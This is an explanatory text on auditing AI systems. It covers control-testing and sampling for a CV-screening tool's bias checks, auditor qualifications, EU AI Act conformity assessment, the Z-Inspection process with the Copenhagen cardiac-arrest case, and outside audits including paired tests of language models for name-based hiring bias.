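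ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework mainly cover how an organisation handles AI in general, while this process checks whether a particular product is ready. It produces a plan of repairs instead of a certificate. The auditors and engineers write some of the documents together, which an outside certifier would avoid. De Weert explains that external auditors must stay impartial, so they don't advise on how to comply, whereas internal auditors work for the company and may recommend improvements.

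These auditors are less independent, since they may have to delay a launch that their employer wants. But a vendor could use both approaches. If it runs the 2020 process before every major launch, a certifier can later treat that process as a control and check whether it took place.

### From a policy to evidence

Suppose the CV tool's vendor has a policy that someone outside the development team must run a bias test on each new version before it goes live. If the impact ratio for sex is below 0.8, the vendor can't release the version until the head of compliance signs a written exception.

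The auditor first judges the design of the control, or whether it would deal with the risk if everyone followed it. This design has gaps because the policy covers only sex, although the vendor's own risk assessment also mentions age, and doesn't state whether a change to the language model's instructions counts as a new version. The auditor also has the staff walk through one recent release from start to finish, because people who are asked what they do often describe the policy instead.

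Next the auditor checks whether the control operated all year. For each release, good evidence would be a sign-off, a test report that names the version, and a computer record showing that the version went live afterwards. A manager's assurance that "we always test" is much weaker evidence.

The auditor should take the list of releases from the system that puts new versions live. A list taken from the folder of test reports, which is an easy mistake to make, would leave out the untested releases the auditor is looking for.

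### How many releases to check

The vendor adjusts the tool separately for each customer, so it made 600 releases in the year. The auditor doesn't have time to examine them all and takes a random sample. If the control fails in a share p of releases, the chance that a sample of n contains no failure is:

**(1 − p)ⁿ**

If a control fails 5% of the time, the chance that a sample of 25 releases contains no failures is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. An auditor who checks 25 releases and finds nothing wrong therefore can't rule out a control that fails one time in twenty. To bring that chance below 5%, the auditor needs to check at least 59 releases (0.95⁵⁹ is about 4.8%).

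| True failure rate | Chance that 25 cases show no failure | Clean cases needed for 95% confidence that the rate is lower |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 29 |
| 5% | 28% | 59 |
| 2% | 60% | 149 |
| 1% | 78% | 299 |

The formula assumes a random sample from a large number of cases. It doesn't apply if the vendor chooses the 25 releases or if they all come from March. With only 52 releases in a year, the auditor could check every one.

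Samples of about 25 are still common in control testing, and they can be reasonable when the auditor has other evidence. For example, the vendor's software might block any release that has no test report. The auditor could then try to release an untested version, confirm that the attempt fails, and check that nobody changed or disabled the block during the year. A script could also compare all 600 releases with the test reports in a few minutes. Sampling would still be useful for questions that need a person to read the file, such as whether a written exception gave a real reason.

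The auditor also repeats some of the calculations from the saved data, because a report doesn't prove that the test was done properly. For example, a vendor that set the wrong reference group in its fairness toolkit could file a clean report for every release.

### From a finding to an opinion

The auditor checks 59 releases and finds that 56 were tested before they went live. The other three were urgent repairs that went live before anyone had tested them.

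That is a failure rate of about 5% in the sample, but the true rate could be as high as about 13% at 95% confidence. Even with only one failure, the auditor would have needed a sample of 93 releases to support the claim that the rate is below 5%.

A useful finding includes the rule, what happened, the cause and the consequence. Here the cause is that engineers can make urgent repairs through a separate route with no bias test. The consequence is that three untested versions scored real applicants, and the auditor should find out how many applicants they scored. An internal auditor could suggest adding a quick test to the urgent route, while a certifier would wait for the vendor to propose a correction and then judge it.

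The next step depends on the type of audit. A certifier grades the finding as a minor or major nonconformity. A finding is major if it casts doubt on whether the management system can do its job, and the vendor must correct it before getting a certificate. For a minor one, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough. If the three cases were rare emergencies, the finding would probably be minor. If engineers had been calling ordinary releases "urgent" to avoid the test, the auditor should grade it as major.

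An auditor who has to give an opinion in the style of a financial audit has four choices:

- An unqualified opinion means that the control worked in all important respects.
- A qualified opinion means that it worked except in a stated respect.
- An adverse opinion means that it didn't work.
- In a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give an opinion for lack of evidence.

The vendor would probably get a qualified opinion, with an exception for urgent releases. Another auditor might call the control ineffective, because engineers are most likely to introduce a fault when they rush an urgent repair.

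### What the qualifications cover

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, offers a certification called Advanced in AI Audit. According to its *Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) Exam Candidate Guide*, the exam is 33% AI governance and risk, 46% AI operations, and 21% auditing tools and techniques. Candidates have two and a half hours to answer 90 multiple-choice questions, of which about 19 should be on tools and techniques. Only the total score counts, so someone who is weak on sampling and evidence can pass by doing well on the rest.

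The guide also lists 23 tasks that the certification supports. Most involve evaluating an organisation's arrangements, such as its data governance, incident handling and suppliers, and whether it has decided who owns each risk. The word "bias" appears once, as an example of what to check in a model's input data. The syllabus covers AI testing techniques and audit sampling, but ISACA bans calculators from the exam, so the exam probably tests whether candidates know when a sample is too small more than whether they can calculate the right size.

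ISACA designed the certification for people who already audit. At launch, candidates had to hold one of three established auditing or accounting qualifications, though ISACA has since changed the prerequisites. The official review course takes about 11 hours, which is a plausible length for teaching experienced auditors about AI but very short for teaching auditing.

The certificate from BABL AI, a consultancy, is open to people without that background. One of its five courses, *Algorithm Auditing & Assurance*, lists about 65 minutes of recorded lectures on independence, criteria, planning, evidence, opinions and materiality. Materiality means how large a problem must be to matter to the people relying on the report. Candidates take an exam and then an exit interview. The interviewer can ask them to defend a judgement, such as whether three untested releases amount to a minor or a major failure,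 which is hard to do with multiple-choice questions.

The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, takes a third approach. Its AI auditing framework, revised in 2024, is guidance for practising auditors. It has parts on governance, management and internal audit, based on the institute's "three lines" model of roles. At the CV tool's vendor, the first line would be the engineers who build the tool and answer for its risks. The second would be the compliance staff who set the 0.8 threshold and challenge the engineers. The third would be the internal auditors, who would report to the board on whether the other two were doing their jobs.

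EU policy for the most capable general-purpose models divides the work similarly. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes separate responsibilities for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance.

ISACA's certification therefore teaches auditors some AI, while BABL AI's introduces auditing to people interested in AI. Anyone who has completed either should be able to follow the vendor's bias test from the policy to the audit opinion. Designing that test, or noticing that it uses the wrong metric, requires the statistics that computing students learn.

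### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes some of this management compulsory for high-risk systems. The provider, meaning the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, must have a quality management system. The conformity assessment before sale covers this quality management system and the Act's requirements for the AI system itself, on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. Some providers need a notified body for this assessment, which is an outside organisation approved by a national authority.

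| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and the other uses in points 2 to 8 of the Act's Annex III | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Other biometric systems in Annex III | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
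| AI in products under the EU safety laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the law for that product requires | 2 August 2028 |

The rule for hiring tools is in Article 43, which Springlex (2024) reproduces. The dates come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to start on 2 August 2026, mainly because standards and national authorities were not ready.

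To assess itself, the CV tool's vendor has to verify that its quality management system meets the Act, check the tool's technical documentation against the requirements for high-risk systems, and confirm that the tool's design process and post-sale monitoring match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. The insurer doesn't have to take these steps because it only uses the tool.

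A notified body examines the same two things, the management system and the technical documentation. It can also obtain the training data, ask for more tests or run its own, and in limited circumstances get access to the trained model. Afterwards it audits the management system periodically. De Weert complained in 2024 that the Act didn't specify what these audits should cover or what methods to use.

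The 2026 amendments also clarified that a manufacturer doesn't need an outside assessor merely because its product contains high-risk AI. If the law for that product lets manufacturers who follow harmonised standards assess themselves, they can still do so, but only if they also apply standards or official specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The amendments moved machinery out of this group and into its own sector's rules.

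Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has requested and listed in the EU's *Official Journal*. If a provider follows one, authorities assume that it meets the requirements the standard covers, which is called a "presumption of conformity". CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI, EN 18286 on quality management, in July. It became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. ISO/IEC 42001 is not listed, so a certificate for it carries no such presumption.

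The other standards were still in development in late October, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The delay matters most to makers of biometric systems, who may assess themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards for the requirements on the AI system. EN 18286 covers only the provider's management. Unless the missing standards or official substitutes arrive by December 2027, these companies will need a notified body to assess their systems.

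The rules also exempt some older systems. If the vendor puts its CV tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to the tool only after its design changes significantly. A vendor that updates its tool every week will have to judge when the changes have become significant, and has an obvious incentive to decide that they haven't. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed.

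### Does a certificate cover the model?

A common objection to this approach is that a company can manage a bad system well. Suppose the vendor sets its threshold for the impact ratio at 0.5. A version with a ratio of 0.73 would pass, and the auditor would find a complete set of test reports and no exceptions. The vendor could then get a certificate while its tool kept putting women at a disadvantage.

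Certifiers can reply that the certificate never covered the tool. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids companies to put a management-system mark on a product or use it in any way that suggests the product conforms to a standard. They can add that a threshold of 0.5 should not pass a competent audit, because the vendor has to assess the tool's effects on applicants and justify its criteria given those effects. And a certificate for the model itself would be out of date after the next release.

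Galisai (2026), a white paper on European AI standards, suggests that general standards set out the process and the evidence a company must keep, while separate documents for each sector set thresholds and acceptance criteria. This is a sensible answer to the objection, but it implies that a process standard is incomplete without the thresholds. An insurer buying a CV tool today may find that nobody has written thresholds for hiring.

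The reply about scope is correct, but buyers can easily miss it. *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), from BSI, the UK's national standards body, introduces EN 18286 as a way to demonstrate "the compliance of high-risk AI systems". A reader could conclude that following the standard shows the system is compliant, but the standard supports only the part of the Act on quality management. The Act itself requires more than that, since even a provider that assesses itself must examine the system's technical documentation.

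The insurer should therefore check that the certificate's scope includes the CV tool, and also get the vendor's thresholds and the latest bias test for the version it is buying.

The calculation that opened the case for auditing management also has a gap, because it assumes that the vendor's check catches nine biased versions in ten. Auditors can tell from the sample of releases that the check took place, but not how many biased versions it catches. If it catches only half, the chance of a biased version reaching customers within a year is about 41% instead of 10%, even if nobody ever skips the check.

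An auditor could measure this by giving the vendor's testers 20 deliberately biased versions mixed in with ordinary ones. If the testers caught 18, the auditor could be 95% confident that the check catches at least about 72% of biases like those. The result would depend on whether the auditor had thought of the right biases, but it would be evidence about the most important control. It would also stay useful after the next update, as long as the vendor kept testing the same way.

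## Trustworthiness as judgement in context: the Z-Inspection process

An auditor who slips deliberately biased versions of a tool into a vendor's tests has to know beforehand which biases matter. That depends on where people use the tool and what they do with its answers, which the auditor can't fully learn from the model or the vendor's management records.

Suppose a program monitors emergency calls and wrongly reports a cardiac arrest eight times a day. In a city where an alert only prompts the dispatcher to ask again whether the patient is breathing, each error delays the call by a few seconds. In a city where every alert automatically sends an ambulance, the errors make eight crews a day unavailable to people who need them. The program is probably acceptable only in the first city, although the model and its error rate are the same in both.

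Roberto Zicari, a computer scientist, and his colleagues built the Z-Inspection assessment process on this kind of reasoning. In *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (2021), Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues argue that the meaning of requirements such as fairness depends on the field and setting. On this view, a team from several disciplines should study a real use of a system before anyone chooses a metric. Vetter, Amann and colleagues recount in *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice* (2023) that the founders, who were computer scientists, came to this view partly by trying to apply the EU's ethics guidelines to a real system. They could assess its technical properties but not the medicine or the ethical dilemmas, so they recruited people who could.

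### From set-up to recommendations

The process has three phases, called set-up, assess and resolve.

During set-up, the team establishes who asked for the inspection, who will see the results, and which affected people it is leaving out. Members check for conflicts of interest. The system's "owner", the organisation responsible for developing or using it, takes part, but if an outside company built the system, that company doesn't join the team. Vetter and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 people and give a model team of 15, with specialists in the field, technical and legal experts, ethicists, a representative of the users, and two owners. The team also agrees on the boundaries of the assessment, such as whether it covers only the insurer's CV tool or also what recruiters do with the scores.

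The assess phase has four main tasks, which the team may repeat:

1. Build scenarios of use. In workshops with the owner, the team describes what the system is for, who deals with it, what each of them expects, and what happens at each step.
2. Collect claims and evidence. The owner has to state specific claims that someone could check. In his slides on the process, Zicari treats a claim without evidence as an assumption, and therefore as a possible risk. If the CV tool's vendor claims to find the best claims handlers but has no data on how the people hired performed, the team records an "issue".
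3. Name the tensions. Members look for values that pull against each other, with the help of a catalogue of common pairs such as accuracy and explainability. They then sort the tensions. A true dilemma has no way out, a dilemma in practice exists only because of current technology or resources, and a false dilemma has a third option that satisfies both values.
4. Map the issues to the EU's seven requirements. Until this point everyone has used their own words. Now they assign each issue to one or more requirements, so that a cardiologist and a lawyer can see whether they are describing the same problem.

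In larger teams, groups of specialists do much of this separately, so that one confident person can't sway everybody, and then merge their lists.

In the resolve phase, the team makes recommendations based on the type of tension. For a true dilemma, it mostly advises the owner to disclose and justify the trade-off. For a dilemma in practice, it might suggest collecting more data. It can also recommend monitoring, since a later update or a change in how people use the system could invalidate the findings.

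### ALTAI, the EU's checklist

The EU's method is much simpler. The expert group that wrote the guidelines presented the final Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) on 17 July 2020, according to *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the energy sector* (2024). An organisation answers questions about its own system under each of the seven requirements. A web version, developed at University College Cork, then produces a score and general recommendations.

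Nobody checks the answers, so a vendor that wrongly believes its data are representative will get the same result as one whose data really are. Vetter and colleagues also found that many questions didn't fit the systems they assessed. For example, a large part of the robustness section is about cyberattacks, but these systems ran on devices with no internet connection.

They still consider ALTAI a good starting point, and there is some evidence that open discussion needs a list alongside it. In *Co-design for Trustworthy AI*, Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues (2026) used Z-Inspection on a tool from Seoul that shows which genes contribute to a person's risk score for type 2 diabetes. They combined it with HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's structured method for assessing effects on human rights. Short of time and experts, they had an AI draft sample answers to part of HUDERIA. Some answers were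 very general, and the experts had to review and refine them substantially, but the exercise raised considerations that the group's own discussions had missed.

### Cardiac arrest in emergency calls

The best-documented assessment concerns a tool in Copenhagen, where emergency dispatchers were missing about a quarter of cardiac arrests outside hospital. Every minute without resuscitation lowers the chance of survival by roughly 10%. Researchers at the city's emergency medical service, led by Stig Nikolaj Blomberg, had a start-up build a program that transcribes calls as they happen and alerts the dispatcher if the words suggest a cardiac arrest.

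Blomberg's team first ran the program on 108,607 recorded calls from 2014, of which 918 were cardiac arrests. Zicari gives the results in his teaching slides on the case:

| | Dispatchers | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests recognised | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| Other calls correctly ruled out | 98.8% | 97.3% |
| Suspected arrests that were real | 33.0% | 20.9% |
| Median time to recognition | 54 seconds | 44 seconds |

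The program therefore recognised just over 100 more arrests than the dispatchers, but it also raised about 1,600 more false alarms, or roughly 15 for each extra arrest. In total, it raised about eight false alarms a day.

A randomised trial with 5,242 calls then tested whether the alerts helped. The program again recognised more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did alone, but dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more than those who didn't. Fewer than one in five alerts were correct.

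This is strong evidence that a model's accuracy isn't enough to show that it is worth using. But showing this required a measurement, and the trial that provided it had finished before the Z-Inspection team began work in September 2020. The team could add an account of why the alerts had failed to help and what else might be wrong.

About 30 people took part, in four working groups on ethics, law and healthcare, healthcare alone, and machine learning. The start-up was not among them. The team had signed no non-disclosure agreement and never saw the model's details, although it did reproduce the trial's findings from anonymised data. Its consolidated list had ten issues and nine tensions. Among the findings were these:

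- Nobody had settled whether dispatchers should follow the alerts or only consider them, or whether they had to justify ignoring one.
- The program reportedly missed more arrests when callers spoke no Danish or had a heavy dialect, or when they weren't in the same room as the patient.
- Dispatchers had consented to the trial, but callers and patients had not.
- Nobody had tested whether the program saved lives. Blomberg's team said a trial at one centre would take about eight years to find out.
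- The program had no certification as a medical device and may have needed it.

The first question, whether dispatchers should have to follow the program's alerts, is hard. Zicari and colleagues reason that letting dispatchers ignore the program will probably cost lives, since it recognised more cardiac arrests than they did. But more than four in five alerts were false, so if dispatchers had to obey every one, callers might start chest compressions on people who didn't need them. The team reasonably left the question open, but dispatchers still have to decide during the call.

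The team made five preliminary recommendations. It advised the owner to explain the alerts to dispatchers, to train the program on more varied calls or warn dispatchers when a call is unlike the training data, to involve patients and callers, to study how the dispatcher's questions affect the program's accuracy, and to ask the authorities about certification.

Some of the reasoning behind these is weak. The paper first presents dispatchers' distrust of the alerts as a hypothesis to verify, then treats it in the first recommendation as a finding of the trial. In the same recommendation, the paper suggests that explanations might mention tone of voice or breath sounds, although the program made its predictions from a transcript. The paper is also inconsistent about the dispatchers' role, saying in one passage that they helped to design the alert and in another that they had no part in designing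 the system. The team classed eight of the nine tensions as true dilemmas, including the one between fairness and accuracy, which its own proposal for more varied training data might ease.

The owner, the emergency service, put the program into use in autumn 2020, before the trial's results appeared in January 2021 and before the assessment was over. Zicari and colleagues don't report any changes made in response to the recommendations, and they left their final results for a later paper.

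Blomberg and a colleague from the emergency service also co-wrote the paper. Zicari and colleagues disclose this and call the exercise a self-assessment carried out jointly with independent experts. Vetter and colleagues use "self-assessments" for the same series of cases, but later refer to "independent third-party assessments". The experts took no money from the owner, so they were more independent than the contractors who audited pymetrics. But critics who objected to pymetrics employees co-writing an audit would probably object here too.

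### How students learn the process

The open lecture notes for *Ethical Implication of AI* are for master's and doctoral students from any relevant field, including law, medicine and computer science. The syllabus starts with fundamental rights, followed by ethical principles and the seven requirements. Students then learn the three phases, the method for organising claims and evidence, and the ALTAI web tool. They also assess a real system in small groups.

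This covers the guidelines more fully than most courses seem to. Aler Tubella, Mora-Cantallops and Nieves (2023), in *How to teach responsible AI in Higher Education*, interviewed 11 teachers, programme coordinators and policymakers, each about a course or programme they knew. Privacy came up in 90% of these, but accountability and societal well-being in only 40% each. The interviewees also found the guidelines abstract and wanted to know, for instance, how a law student should evaluate robustness.

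Westerlund's *Starting the Assessment process* sets out a midterm assignment in which teams of three to five students choose an AI product or service used in healthcare. They agree on the boundaries of their assessment, analyse scenarios of use, identify ethical issues and tensions, and present a report as slides. They also learn to distinguish claims they can check, such as "98% accurate", from claims they can't, such as "very accurate".

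The lesson's worked example shows how easily a reviewer can overlook missing evidence. The hypothetical owner of a tutoring tool for Basque universities claims to look for bias with software such as Fairlearn. The sample response calls this a positive approach and asks how the owner will divide the Basque population into groups, which is a good question about context. But it doesn't ask to see any results.

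A team of five students also can't include all the specialists the process calls for, and probably can't question the product's owner. Training at Carleton University's Trustworthy AI Lab is closer to a real assessment. Its summer master's course, Responsible Artificial Intelligence, is organised around Z-Inspection, and the lab supports student projects on systems that outside organisations use. For final projects on generative AI, it encourages students to find their own interdisciplinary team of experts. Recruiting those experts and getting them to agree may be the most realistic part of the training.

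### Would another team find the same problems?

Two auditors who calculate an impact ratio from the same records should get the same number, but two Z-Inspection teams assessing the same system might not even list the same issues. The obvious test would be to give one system to two separate teams, which neither Zicari and colleagues nor Vetter and colleagues report doing.

The nearest evidence comes from a single team of more than 40 experts, who assessed a system that scored lung damage in COVID-19 patients and listed over 50 issues. Vetter and colleagues found that different working groups within the team had assigned similar issues to "vastly different" requirements. They wrote software to group issues with similar meanings because the working groups often described the same problem in different terms, which made the lists difficult to merge by hand.

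They regard the variety as a strength, because people from different backgrounds notice different things. This is a fair reply when teams differ only in how they label a problem. If one group files an unexplained alert under transparency and another files it under human oversight, the hospital can still get the same advice. The reply is weaker if one team notices that the program fails callers with a heavy dialect and another doesn't. *Auditing of AI* (2024), a review of the field, describes the structured way experts reach agreement as a key feature of Z-Inspection, but agreement within one team doesn't show that a second team would agree with the first.

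Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that many steps are subjective, and that a team may overlook something through bias or lack of knowledge. They compare the process to scientific peer review, in which outside experts give advice without claiming to certify anything. The comparison is apt. The issues a team identifies deserve investigation, but a short list of issues is poor evidence that the system has few problems.

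### Time, money and consequences

According to the dates in Zicari's slides, assessments have taken between five and twenty months. The cardiac arrest case took seven, and a Dutch province's program for monitoring heathland from satellite images took six. The experts work unpaid, but an organisation that had to hire, for example, 15 of them for six days each at €800 a day would pay €72,000. A hospital might find that reasonable for a system that affects thousands of patients, but few organisations could afford it for every tool they buy. A vendor that updates its product weekly would also release about 26 new versions during a six-month assessment.

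Relying on volunteers also has drawbacks. Vetter and colleagues say that contributions were uneven and that, without available experts, they couldn't do code reviews, security reviews or red-teaming, which are the checks most likely to catch an owner's false claim about the software.

No one has to act on the recommendations either. Vetter and colleagues describe the process as voluntary and dependent on the owner's good faith, and concede that an owner could ignore the results or withhold information. They call getting owners to act an open problem. Zicari and colleagues reply that organisations that volunteer tend to be open to change. That is probably true, but it also means that the organisations that most need an inspection are the least likely to ask for one.

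The process seems to have more influence when it starts early. Two defensible expert opinions conflicted during the design of a tool to help dermatologists understand an AI's verdicts on skin lesions, and the discussion led the owners to revise the tool's main goal. The assessors of the Korean diabetes tool concluded that it wasn't ready for clinical use before any clinic depended on it. By contrast, Copenhagen's dispatchers were already using their program when the recommendations arrived.

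Supporters also think the process can help prepare for regulation. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) argues that a broad ethical assessment can lay the groundwork for the more administrative steps of compliance. It adds that Z-Inspection has brought healthcare systems closer to ethical principles and increased stakeholders' trust, but it cites work by Zicari and colleagues for this. A system's owner could provide better evidence by agreeing, during set-up, to publish the recommendations and answer each one in writing within a year.

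## Investigation from outside the company

A Z-Inspection team needs an invitation, and the system's owner helps decide what the team examines. Investigators who work from outside the company think the auditee should have no say in what they examine. A company has little reason to commission an audit of a problem it already knows about and can't request one for a problem it hasn't noticed.

American Airlines ran SABRE, a reservation system that travel agents used to book flights on many airlines. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) recounts that American's staff saw that agents tended to choose the first flight listed, and set the sorting rules to favour the airline's own flights. An auditor hired to check SABRE's speed and reliability would probably have passed it. Travel agents and rival airlines noticed that the top flight was often longer and more expensive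 than the alternatives, and federal investigations followed. American's president then told Congress that the airline had built the system to favour its own flights.

In other cases, the people affected notice what the company missed. Verma and colleagues describe how Twitter users noticed in 2020 that the site's automatic photo cropping often favoured white faces over Black ones, and ran public experiments to check. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) reports that the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney came across a similar pattern in Google's ads through ordinary use. Her formal test in 2013 found that the ads were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record beside Black-sounding names.

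Outsiders' choices of what to investigate also leave gaps, because they can only pursue what they can see or suspect. For example, a rejected applicant who never learns that a tool scored her CV has no reason to investigate the tool.

### From landlords to algorithms

Activists in the 1940s sent people of different races to ask about the same housing and compared the answers, according to *AI Auditing* (2026), a lecture by Head and Metaxa for a University of Pennsylvania course. Sandvig and colleagues credit economists at the US housing department with developing the formal "audit study" in the 1970s. Hired testers posed as tenants, job applicants or car buyers. But two testers always differ in more than race, and testers who know what result the researcher expects may help produce it.

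Written applications solve both problems. In 2004 the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan published a study in which they answered about 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious CVs. CVs with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, a gap of about three percentage points.

The early housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords, without accusing any particular one. Researchers who adapted the method to software faced a new difficulty, because auditing a search engine means auditing a named company. Sandvig and colleagues expected organised opposition, particularly from guilty companies.

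### Five ways to audit without the company's help

Sandvig and colleagues set out five designs, which students of outside auditing still learn.

| Design | What the researcher does | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | Reads the program | Which inputs and rules it uses | Behaviour also depends on the data, and companies rarely release code |
| User survey | Asks users what they saw, or collects their screens | What real people receive | Can't separate causes; memory is unreliable |
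| Scraping | Has a script send many queries | Patterns in public content | No random assignment, and little view of personalised results |
| Simulated users ("sock puppets") | Has software pose as users who differ in one respect | Whether that difference changes the results | Fake users may not behave like real ones |
| Recruited users | Has people carry out set tasks and return the results | The effect of a chosen difference, with real people at the keyboard | Cost, and people differ in other ways |

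Code review seldom reveals how a complex program will behave, though it sounds like the most thorough method. After Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers disagreed in public about what that part did. They made progress by running it on data and looking at the results.

Sandvig and colleagues preferred recruited users, mainly because they thought US computer-misuse law would make simulated users impractical in many important cases. This was too pessimistic. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, lists simulated users as one of the two main methods for studying such platforms. The scientific objection to simulated users has held up better. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) warns that they may be poor approximations of real users. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits with simulated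 users and found that the results reproduced poorly and stayed valid only for a short time.

Metaxa has since widened the method twice. A 2021 guide by Metaxa, Park and colleagues, also called *Auditing Algorithms*, extended it from testing for discrimination to drawing any conclusion about how a closed system works. In a lecture, Metaxa gives the example of a rumour that Uber charges more when a customer's phone battery is low. An auditor could test this rumour even though no law protects people with low batteries from discrimination.

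In the second extension, auditors study a system's users as well as the system itself. CITP's *The Future of Algorithm Auditing is Sociotechnical* (2023) announces a talk by Metaxa on this idea and on Intervenr, software that runs in volunteers' browsers over several weeks. Metaxa's group used it to test whether targeted ads work better than others. They recorded the ads volunteers saw for a week, then swapped ads between pairs of volunteers. The targeted ads did better, but people began to get used to the swapped ones within a week. An audit of the targeting software alone would have missed this, because the change was in the users.

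### A paired test of a language model

A journalist who suspects the insurer's CV tool of bias can't log in to it. But if the vendor has named the language model the tool is built on, the journalist can buy access to that model and have it rank applicants. In the test below, the journalist checks whether the model treats the same CV differently under a Black-sounding and a white-sounding name.

1. **Fix the outcome first.** The model will rank 20 applicants, and the top two make the shortlist. An average CV therefore has a 10% chance.
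2. **Prepare the CVs.** Collect several hundred from the relevant occupation and remove names, photographs and anything else that suggests race.
3. **Choose many names.** With only two names, the result might be about those two. Names also suggest age and class, so the journalist should match them on both as far as possible.
4. **Build the pairs.** Put each CV into a pool with 19 different applicants, once under each name. Everything else in the two pools stays the same, including the order.
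5. **Vary the order between pairs.** Each CV should appear near the top of the list as often as near the bottom.
6. **Run every pool in a new session.** Use one version of the model and the same instructions throughout, and save every answer.
7. **Add two checks.** Swap names within the same group to see how much the answers vary by chance. Then remove a qualification from some copies to confirm that the test can detect a real disadvantage.

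Steps 4 and 5 draw on *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026). In its tests, five models ranked four applications equal every time when only the names differed. They did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties weren't evidence of racial fairness. The models also usually recognised such comparisons as bias tests. Ranking the CV against different applicants avoids the automatic tie and makes the test less obvious. Order matters because the applicant listed first gained about 0.11 of a place, an effect at least as large as any from the names.

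Next comes the number of pairs. Suppose the journalist wants to be able to tell a shortlisting rate of 10% from one of 7%, roughly the gap that Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers. For two separate groups, the number needed in each is:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the gap if it exists, at 80%. With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.07, the required sample size is 7.84 × 0.1551 / 0.0009, or about 1,350 per group.

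Pairing can reduce the number a lot. If the model shortlists 4% of CVs only under the white-sounding name and 1% only under the other, the gap is still three points, but about 430 pairs are enough. The journalist won't know those percentages beforehand, so 1,350 pairs is a sensible plan. That means 2,700 requests, which a script can send in an afternoon. The pairs should come from many different CVs, because 1,350 pairs built from ten CVs would mostly show how the model treats those ten.

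To analyse the results, the journalist can ignore every pair in which both versions got the same answer. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the white-named version made the shortlist, and c the number in which only the Black-named version did. McNemar's test then calculates:

**(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)**

A result above 3.84 would be unlikely if names made no difference. If the pairs share CVs, the journalist should also check the result with a method that accounts for the overlap.

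Even a clear result would apply only to the model with the journalist's instructions. The vendor's tool may use different instructions or remove names before the text reaches the model.

### What recent tests found

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a much larger test on 14 language models. They took 6,006 real entry-level job postings and made four pairs of fictitious candidates for each, identical within each pair except for racially distinctive names. Each model assessed all 24,024 pairs, seeing one candidate at a time and answering yes or no on whether to offer a phone screen.

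GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. It treated the two candidates differently in only 1,396 pairs, favouring the white-named candidate in 953 and the Black-named candidate in 443. McNemar's test gives a statistic of about 186, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white-sounding names. Nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after a correction for the number of models tested. Most of the newer models also favoured women.

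The sample is large enough to take these gaps seriously, but the claim that bias reversed "across model generations" rests on a single model from 2023. Gao and colleagues suggest that companies' later training caused the change, though their data can't confirm this.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models on hiring, lending and medical triage, and none of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant effect of names after correction. For hiring, the racial gap in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 points, which chance could easily explain. The study used only 12 base profiles for each field, so its results may be less informative about other kinds of applicant. Vohra and Ravikiran don't present the results as certifying that the models are fair.

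An audit's result can depend on whether it changes only the name on a CV or other details too. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs and asked five models, in two recruiting roles, to estimate a salary. Average estimates were 1% to 3% higher for male versions in all ten combinations of model and role. But the versions also differed in descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. A smaller experiment separated the effect of these words from that of the name, title and pronouns. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

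Most newer models in one study favoured women for a phone screen, while every model in another estimated higher pay for men. The studies used different models and cues, and their results need not conflict. An employer that uses a model for both tasks should test it on both.

### Gender Shades

Outside auditors often cite Gender Shades, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, as evidence that publishing results gets systems fixed. They tested commercial software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that predicted a person's gender from a photograph, using 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

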